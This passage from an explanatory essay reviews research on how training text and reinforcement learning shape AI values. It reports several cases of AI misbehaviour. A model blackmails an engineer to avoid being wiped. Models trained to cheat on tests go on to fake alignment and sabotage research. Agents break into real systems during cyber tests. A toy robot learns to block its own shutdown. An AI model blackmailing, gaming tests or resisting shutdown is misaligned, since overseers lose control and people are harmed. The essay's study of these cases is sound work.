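The good documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions they didn't cover. Adding them worked much better than removing the existing discussion of AI, even though the model was still trained on all the alarming material. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because in many of the good documents the AI considers the harmful action and decides against it, whereas the filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI in such situations.

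The evidence for harm from bad documents is weaker. A model choosing at random between the two options would score 50%, so neither 51% nor the baseline's 45% shows a clear preference for misbehaving. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because the researchers presented every question in both orders. The baseline had the strongest position bias, but with most prompt formats the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A model that ignored the content of a fifth of the questions and made the bad choice on 31% of the rest would score only about 35%, so position bias of this size can't explain most of the gap between the filtered model and the baseline.

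Stronger evidence comes from models trained on the misaligned documents only late in training. On the matching questions, models chose the bad option 67.2% of the time when the documents were added during midtraining alone, and 73.5% of the time when they were added in a further billion tokens of training afterwards. These models also chose the bad option in a clear majority of cases on the other questions.

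The held-back questions are a limited test of how far the effect spreads, because they describe new situations but have the same author, format and general themes as the rest. On standard personality tests, the models hardly differed in traits such as agreeableness, which suggests that they learned something fairly narrow from the documents. The researchers also tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these helped much less than documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest that most of a novel is scenery and plot, or that models this small can't apply its lessons to such different situations.

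### What was left after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of bad choices on the matching questions before and after post-training. In the "after" column, a prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Added documents | When the model read them | Before post-training | After |
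|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| None, AI discussion filtered out | – | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned AI | After midtraining | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Aligned AI | After midtraining | 0.9% | 9.4% |

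The benefit of the good documents lasted regardless of when the model read them. But the model that read about misaligned AI throughout its training ended up better than the baseline, at 20.9% against 33.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bad text makes bad models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to find and suppress, which would fit the finding that keeping bad text and marking it works. That doesn't explain why the same documents did lasting harm when the model read them late in training. The model that read them throughout also improved sharply at the start of midtraining, while it was still reading them, and the researchers have no explanation for that. Their budget allowed only one training run for each condition, so some of the unexpected results may be due to chance.

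The baseline is also weak. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two ordinary open models of about the same size, made bad choices 7.7% and 13.3% of the time with the same prompt, without being trained on special documents about AI. Those models are more capable and had different training, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a developer can reach a similar score by other means. The safety examples in Tice and colleagues' post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and hardly at all with an AI seeking power. Better-targeted examples might have closed much of the gap.

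Further training on harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code barely changed the scores. But after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four models became broadly misaligned, and the one that had been trained on text about well-behaved AI was no more resistant than the others. After training on risky financial advice, one version of that model recommended "absolute censorship" when the researchers asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

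All these scores come from models' answers to single multiple-choice questions. The models were too weak for long tasks with tools, where an AI would have to act on its choice over many steps. The robot experiments showed how much a model's actions can differ from its written answers, even when the model is much stronger.

### A rule for taking turns

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to ships' crews. Under a "Charter", each run goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest runs that year. One version of the largest model was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and another was trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew.

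Both versions then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the Charter and profit favoured the same crew. When later tested on cases where the two aims conflicted, the first version followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Because the examples fit both aims, the documents determined which one each version followed, as a useful prior should.

The researchers next changed 164 of the examples (2%) so that they contradicted what the model had read. The first version now followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit only 46% of the time. Yet the first version's output still described the Charter accurately and stated a preference for following rules over making money.

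Bayes' rule makes this less surprising. All 164 examples that distinguished the two aims favoured the profit motive, and the other 8,028 fitted both equally well, so they weren't evidence for either. If each of the 164 only doubled the odds of the profit motive, 20 of them would cancel a prior of a million to one in favour of the Charter. A prior from text is most useful when later training is ambiguous, and a small number of consistent mistakes in that training can outweigh it.

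Text was also a poor substitute for demonstrations. In another experiment, the job examples demonstrated only five of the Charter's seven clauses. Training on documents about the Charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples.

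Baines and colleagues used an invented world so that earlier training text wouldn't interfere, but this probably makes the Charter easier to dislodge than a norm such as honesty, which has support throughout human writing. They also point out that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they used. However, they cite a March 2026 OpenAI study with mixed results, which found no clear improvement from such documents in more realistic conversations and tasks.

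### When a model resorts to blackmail

Human writing contains plenty of deceit and revenge, and both its heroes and its villains will do almost anything to stay alive. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies sometimes behaved in similar ways. In one scenario, a model is told to serve American interests and handle a company's email. The emails reveal that the company is about to wipe the model, and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. One wrote that this was "an ethical gray area" and that it could no longer serve American interests if it stopped running.

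Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, either in the examples meant to teach good conduct or in those meant to teach skills. They found more support for a third explanation, that in situations its safety training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI would act. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of the model using tools to act alone, and the scenario resembled the start of a thriller. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That fits the third explanation, because the safety training had attached good behaviour to the Claude character.

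If the model's pretrained expectations caused the behaviour, changing them should reduce it. The researchers had a model write stories about AIs that follow Anthropic's "constitution", a document describing the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. An experimental model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after it was trained on a large set of these stories and documents about the constitution. Fiction worked better here than it had for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because the model was more capable or because the stories explained their characters' reasoning.

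Training examples seem to improve a model's behaviour much more when they include the reasons for acting well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI passing up similar temptations reduced misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user rather than the AI faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, produced the same improvement. This suggests that a model can learn principles from text and apply them in different circumstances.

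Anthropic went further in public, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). The experiments don't establish that this text caused the blackmail, because good stories could reduce blackmail whatever its cause. Removing the evil-AI text and repeating the blackmail test would check the claim more directly. Tice and colleagues did remove such text, but they also removed neutral discussion of AI, and they measured answers to two-choice questions rather than blackmail.

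Another criticism is that the test provides no evidence of what models want. The Next Web (2026) says the simplest explanation is that the scenario matched a familiar plot and the model continued it, without needing any goal of its own. The finding about names gives this some support, and is also a good reason not to treat 65% as an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. But an assistant with access to email can send the threat whether or not it has a goal, and the harm to Kyle would be the same. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy, since a pattern learned from stories should change if the stories in the training text change.

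### Would it be safer to avoid human text?

According to an investor quoted in WIRED's April 2026 profile of David Silver, Silver thinks AI systems that depend less on human behaviour may be easier to align. That would be another argument for Ineffable Intelligence's plan, which Huang and Lin sum up as "No pre-training. No imitation." in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for the venture capital firm Sequoia.

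Training a system without human text could remove some sources of bad behaviour. The system couldn't copy blackmail from a thriller, and it wouldn't have already learned a villain's character that training on a few thousand bad examples could bring out. At first, it would also lack the information that people keep affairs secret. But a system able to run a business would have to learn how people respond to threats, and it might then find uses for them.

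The blackmailing model's argument about its goal does not depend on stories. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per errand, and its owner plans to switch it off tonight, which would prevent 200 future errands. Blocking the switch takes as long as five errands, so a policy that blocks it earns 195 more points. If the robot has chances to try this in training, and the reward doesn't penalise it, RL will favour blocking the switch, even if the robot has no fear of death and has never encountered science fiction.

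Reward can teach deception in the same way. In a simplified poker hand with one point in the pot, Alice has a certain winner half the time and a certain loser otherwise, and only she can see which. She may bet one point, and Bob must then either match the bet or give up the pot. If Alice bets only on winners, Bob learns to give up whenever she bets, and she averages half a point per hand.

Now let q be the share of her bets that are bluffs. When Bob matches a bet, he gains two points if it is a bluff and loses one if it isn't, so on average he gains

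2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1.

When q = 1/3, he gains nothing by either matching or giving up. Alice gets q to 1/3 by betting on every winner and half of her losers, which raises her average to 0.75 points. An agent trained only to win points therefore has a reason to mislead its opponent. For example, Pluribus, a 2019 program that learned six-player poker by self-play without any human games, bluffed successfully against professionals.

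Bluffing is part of poker, so nobody would call the poker program Pluribus dishonest for doing it. But any agent has the same incentive to mislead when it has information that people lack and its reward depends on what they believe. The simulated hand that fooled its human rater learned to do so without training on any text.

Leaving out human text would also remove accounts of people and machines that could have gained by deceiving someone but chose not to. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding accounts like these helped far more than removing accounts of bad behaviour. The designers of an agent trained only on reward would have to teach it honesty through that reward, which can penalise only the deception they detect.

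## What later reinforcement learning does to values learned from text

After a leading model has learned from text and acquired its assistant character, developers usually train it with long reinforcement learning runs on scored tasks, such as fixing software. Values learned from text are of limited use unless they persist through this stage.

### What reward can change

Suppose a language model controls the pharmacy robot, and the owner trains the model on thousands of errands with a reward for speed. This training could change the model's behaviour in three ways.

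Reinforcement learning could *select* a behaviour that the model learned from human writing but showed only occasionally, and make it common. Before this training, the robot might ask on 2% of its visits whether there is a separate counter for collections. Asking saves time, so by the end of training it asks on 90% of visits.

Reinforcement learning could lead the model to discover a strategy it would not have produced before. Over thousands of errands, the robot might find that a particular pattern of phone calls and arrival times always gets its prescriptions filled first. If the strategy is new, nobody will have written about whether it is fair to the other customers.

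It could also *override* a norm by rewarding conduct that the model's assistant character would refuse, such as pushing past the old man.

To tell whether RL selected a behaviour or discovered it, a researcher could keep a copy of the model from before the RL and run it many times on the same tasks. If a behaviour has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-thousand behaviour, 5,000 attempts give a 99.3% chance. If the old copy does something occasionally and the model does it constantly after RL, RL has selected it. If the old copy never does it in a million attempts, RL has probably discovered it.

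Detecting an override also requires testing how the model judged the behaviour before RL. At that stage, a model may push into a queue once in a thousand visits and still rate pushing in as wrong, so RL can select an existing behaviour and override a norm at the same time. The same test is needed after RL. If the model still rates its new behaviour as wrong, the norm has survived as knowledge but no longer controls the robot. If it rates the behaviour as acceptable, RL has changed its judgement as well. Tests on unrelated tasks would show whether the change had spread beyond queues.

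### Learning from its own attempts

In *on-policy* RL, a model learns only from attempts that it has just made itself, which limits what the training can change. In the simplest version, each action has a score, and actions with higher scores are more probable. On average, a training step changes the score of action a by

η · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄).

Here η is the step size, π(a) is the action's current probability, r(a) is its reward, and r̄ is the model's current average reward. The factor π(a) appears because the model can't learn from an action it doesn't try. Suppose pushing in earns a reward of 1 and waiting earns 0. If the robot pushes in on 1% of visits, the score for pushing in rises by about 0.0099η per step. If it pushes in once in a million visits, the score rises about 10,000 times more slowly.

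Rarity therefore protects a norm better during training than the anchored-policy formula suggests, because the formula describes the ideal end of training and a real run may stop long before then.

Training on written examples can push a model towards an answer it would never have given by itself. RL trains on the model's own attempts, so it should usually disturb the model's other habits less, although habits that depend on the same weights can still shift. But this no longer protects against a bad action once something, such as a hint in the prompt, makes that action common enough for the model to try it.

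### When cheating on tests spreads

RL on programming tasks often produces specification gaming, which developers call *reward hacking*. The model earns its reward when its program passes a set of tests, so it may learn to pass them without solving the problem. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat this way can lead to much worse behaviour.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises that study and reproduces its main result with an open model. After Anthropic's models learned to cheat on programming tasks, they also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. This is emergent misalignment, as in the experiments with bad advice, but here rewards for cheating caused it. Anthropic's most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still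 cheated, but the wider misbehaviour didn't develop.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt also hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Training lasted only 24 steps, but in the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end.

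The researchers then scored each model's misalignment. An automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour in conversation. In one further scenario, the model could use blackmail to block a new system for monitoring it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand the model's trading programme. Misalignment rose when the cheating began, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the prompt said "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models learned to cheat but scored about as well on alignment as those that never learned to.

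The reward was the same with and without the sentence permitting cheating, so the difference must come from what cheating meant in each case. Persona selection offers a possible explanation. Cheating without permission suggests a character who breaks rules, while cheating with permission is compatible with a well-behaved one. The boat in CoastRunners also exploited its score, but it had learned no rule-breaking character from text that it could adopt. Learning from text made it possible for cheating to spread into other bad behavior here, and also for one sentence to prevent that.

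The remedy isn't fully reliable. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit from it in the models tested. A separate study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and that a good prompt may be hard to choose in advance.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the lesson before RL began, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model seemed to have learned the lesson, since it spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debates, and approved of examples of its own cheating.

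Yet RL made this model *more* misaligned than the one not trained on the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other model. The documents had already made it somewhat worse in the blackmail scenario before any RL, but the gap remained when the researchers left that scenario out.

In a further test, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views not previously connected to it. Models trained on these documents did adopt those views after learning to cheat. Adding a new association therefore seems easier than removing one the model already has. Some of what a model learns from text is very persistent, including associations its developers would like to remove. A model's stated opinion of cheating also poorly predicted how learning to cheat would affect it.

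### Cooperation in models trained to reason

Developers use RL to train models to reason at length before answering. Several studies suggest that this makes them more selfish. Most of the evidence comes from *public-goods games*, in which each player decides whether to put money into a common pot. The organiser then multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing.

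Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested models on a game for groups of four in which contributions to a shared pot are doubled and split equally. A player who puts in 100 points gets 50 back, and so loses 50, while each of the others gains 50. The group does best when everybody contributes, but each player does better by keeping the points. The researchers ran a single round 100 times for each model.

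| Comparison | Contributed without extended reasoning | Contributed with it | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% | Training and reasoning |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% | Training and reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 0% | Training and reasoning |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99% | 93% | Reasoning only |
| GPT-4o, answering directly or in 15 steps | 96% | 33% | Reasoning only |

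GPT-4o became much less generous when it worked through the decision in steps, even though its weights were the same in both conditions (bottom row). In one trial, the last step it set itself was to secure its own interest. Because a fall similar to those in the top three rows occurred without further training, those rows are weaker evidence than they seem that RL wears away cooperation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained generous even with extended thinking, so reasoning doesn't always lead to selfishness.

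Keeping the money is also the standard answer in game-theory textbooks, which are part of human writing. A model that gives this answer may be following those textbooks rather than other kinds of text. If so, RL has selected a behaviour that human writing already supported.

The selfish choice was bad for the group. When Li and Shirado had the models play ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, whose contributions fell as the game went on.

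People often keep cooperation going by punishing those who don't contribute. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models this option in a 15-round game between seven copies of the same model. Before each round, every player chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Each player then had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to the group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. When all seven were in one group, a player got back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token contributed.

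| Player | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Share contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high (one run only) | 12.6 | 30% |

One o1-mini player wrote that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". o1-mini earned about 40 tokens a round, while Llama earned about 47. However, o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort increased, so more reasoning does not always make models more selfish. To enforce the norm, people used punishments more often than rewards, while every model, even the cooperative ones, used rewards more often.

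Results from newer models make a general decline look unlikely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Developer explained differences in cooperation better than model size, generation or reasoning ability did. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash and its thinking version cooperated at similar rates, 28.5% and 26.5%.

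de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, used 20 rounds of the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 5 points if they cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. Three recent reasoning models cooperated 52% to 57% of the time, and three older models without extended reasoning 43% to 57%. The newer models depended heavily on how the other player behaved. They cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one.

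The researchers also tried a game in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does. The newer models cooperated every time, but the older ones did so only about 60% of the time. The older models apparently didn't always understand the payoffs, so their choices in the other games aren't clear evidence of their values.

The last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma tests values better than earlier rounds, because the other player can no longer retaliate. With a generous partner, Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated in that round and GPT-5.2 never did. Both are reasoning models, so something else in their training must explain the difference.

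These rates clearly depend a great deal on the rules, opponents and wording, so none of them measures a fixed trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's single-round prisoner's dilemmas and in 8.3% of Affonso's cooperation games, and its rate in de Melo and colleagues' experiment fell between those two. De Melo and colleagues recommend testing one fixed model with different amounts of reasoning. To isolate the effect of RL, researchers would also need to test the same model from before RL, with the same amount of reasoning.

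### Drifting back towards the pretraining text

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) finds that post-training has a less lasting effect on a model than pretraining does. Pretrained models tend to keep the distribution of outputs they learned from their original text, a tendency the paper calls *elasticity*. If developers train a model to behave in a certain way and then train it in the opposite direction, it returns towards that distribution, and it returns faster the more thoroughly they aligned it.

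Ji and colleagues explain this by treating training as data compression. Roughly, a model has limited capacity, and it gains more from fitting an enormous pretraining corpus than from fitting a small set of alignment examples. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to the alignment examples worsens most.

A model that drifts back towards its pretraining may lose the character its developers wanted, because the dependable assistant is mostly a product of post-training. Elasticity therefore helps only if the pretraining text itself encourages good conduct, which Tice and colleagues tried to arrange with their documents about well-behaved AI. The finding about faster return also concerns fine-tuning that reverses earlier fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of a model's character would survive months of RL for high scores.

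### Norms that gave way to the task

Two investigations in 2026 examined models that broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Current models can explain why breaking into other people's computers is wrong, so the question is why that knowledge didn't stop them.

The evaluation group METR examined a July incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The agents seemed to want mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Knowing how graders work is useful on almost any scored task, so RL could easily strengthen an interest in graders. The incident alone can't establish that RL was the cause, but it fits the description of an override, because the agents put the score ahead of a norm they presumably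 knew.

Anthropic reached a different diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four cases involving Claude models. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions.

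In a simulation, nobody owns the computer and nobody gets hurt, so the norm doesn't apply. The Claude models could keep the norm and still do harm, because they were too ready to believe whatever let them continue. People do this too, when they decide that a queue has probably closed or that an old man isn't really waiting. A test of moral knowledge would not detect the problem, because the model is given the facts and only has to judge what is right.

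Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, sees a larger danger in this kind of training. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that he told an audience in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. The concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

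The experiments on reward hacking support part of this warning, since a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more willing to blackmail and frame people. METR's finding about the agents' motive is consistent with it too. But in the programming experiment, one sentence in the prompt prevented most of the spread from cheating to other harmful behavior, and models from different companies behave very differently after heavy RL. The evidence supports Christiano's account of what can go wrong much better than it supports the three-year figure, which is a personal forecast.

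### A sealed world

Byrnes, the safety researcher who expects further RL to dilute the influence of human text, supports this view with a thought experiment. Millions of AIs spend the equivalent of thousands of years sealed inside a virtual world, where no human can send them new text or correct their mistakes. When we open that world, we want to find that they have invented new fields of science and technology, as people have done since the Stone Age.

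Byrnes thinks written notes would not be enough to store what the AIs learned, so the AIs would have to keep changing their own weights. If they kept every new idea that seemed right, their errors would build up over the centuries. Byrnes concludes that they must select ideas by results, for example by keeping an idea if it helps to build a machine that works. This selection would eventually account for nearly all of their training, diluting the decency they had learned from human writing and leaving systems that pursue their objective ruthlessly.

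Byrnes doubts that language models could do this at all. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* describes a hypothetical model trained on text with no trace of linear algebra, then given a linear algebra textbook and asked to extend the subject. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because the ideas build on one another and the model would have to make sense of them again for each word it writes. A person would spend weeks studying, and their brain would change as they learned.

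A commenter replies that the model could write explanatory notes for itself and build on them, and that RL could teach it to write better ones. Nobody in the discussion has tested this. The result would matter for values as well as ability, because if notes are enough, the weights can stay unchanged, along with whatever values they contain. People could also read the notes to see whether the model's aims were changing.

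The claim that reinforcement learning dilutes values learned from text because it makes up most of the training also needs more support. The amount of later training doesn't by itself weaken a value. In the experiment with the ships' crews, thousands of examples that fitted both aims didn't turn the model away from the Charter, but the few that contradicted it did. Similarly, a century of training on proving theorems might leave a model's honesty intact if lying never helped it prove one.

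This reply is only partly reassuring, because so few contrary examples were enough. Over thousands of years, AIs that work together and compete for resources would meet many situations in which deception would benefit them. If selection by results rewards deception even occasionally, and nothing counteracts this, the contrary examples will keep accumulating.

### Keeping up character training

Developers could supply that push by continuing to train a model's character while it learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers this approach for models that keep learning after release. At present, a company can make safety training the last stage of training before release. If a model keeps learning from its work, safety training no longer comes last, because the work becomes further training that nobody designed with the model's character in mind.

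The post compares this to what jobs do to people. Someone who earns more by billing more hours may become less honest about their time, and a salesperson may become more manipulative. The post suggests giving a model a little character training every day before it goes back to work. It also recommends limiting how far the model can move from the version its developers tested, and storing what it learns as readable text where possible.

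Reflection, as well as reward, could change such a model's values. The model might notice that honesty and kindness sometimes conflict, decide that one always comes first, and store that conclusion in memory. People do something similar when they start from ordinary moral views and become utilitarians, who judge every action by its effect on total welfare. According to the post, some of these changes would probably be improvements, but they would be hard to predict. If many copies of a model shared one memory, a change in one copy could spread to the others.

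Some who disagree with Byrnes argue that a model's existing values can help it keep those values during later reinforcement learning. People interpret new experiences based on what they already care about, and often notice when success at a task has drawn them away from those things. A well-behaved model might do the same, and regular character training would help keep it well behaved.

Byrnes answers that character training depends on what the model learned from human text, which is the very thing it is supposed to preserve. In one common method, the model writes an answer after a statement that it will be honest, and is then trained on that answer. This works because, in human writing, people who say they will be honest usually are. If everyone in that writing who promised honesty then lied, the same method would train the model to lie. As a model's weights move away from their pretrained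 state, there is less reason to expect the promise to produce honest answers.

A developer could instead use a frozen copy of the original model as a judge. Byrnes expects that strong training against a fixed judge would teach the model to fool it, and that weak training would not reverse the drift. The text-adventure agents had a milder form of the first problem, because a classifier could restrain them only where it recognised the harm.

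Whether character training can keep a model honest during RL depends on how effective each session is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a day of RL lowers the odds that a model behaves honestly by 10%, and a daily session of character training raises them by 12%. Together they multiply the odds by 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008, so the odds slowly rise. If the sessions become half as effective, the daily factor is 0.9 × 1.06 = 0.954, and after 100 days the odds are below 1% of what they were. Researchers could measure the real figures by alternating RL and character training on an open model and checking whether each character-training session has less effect than the one before.
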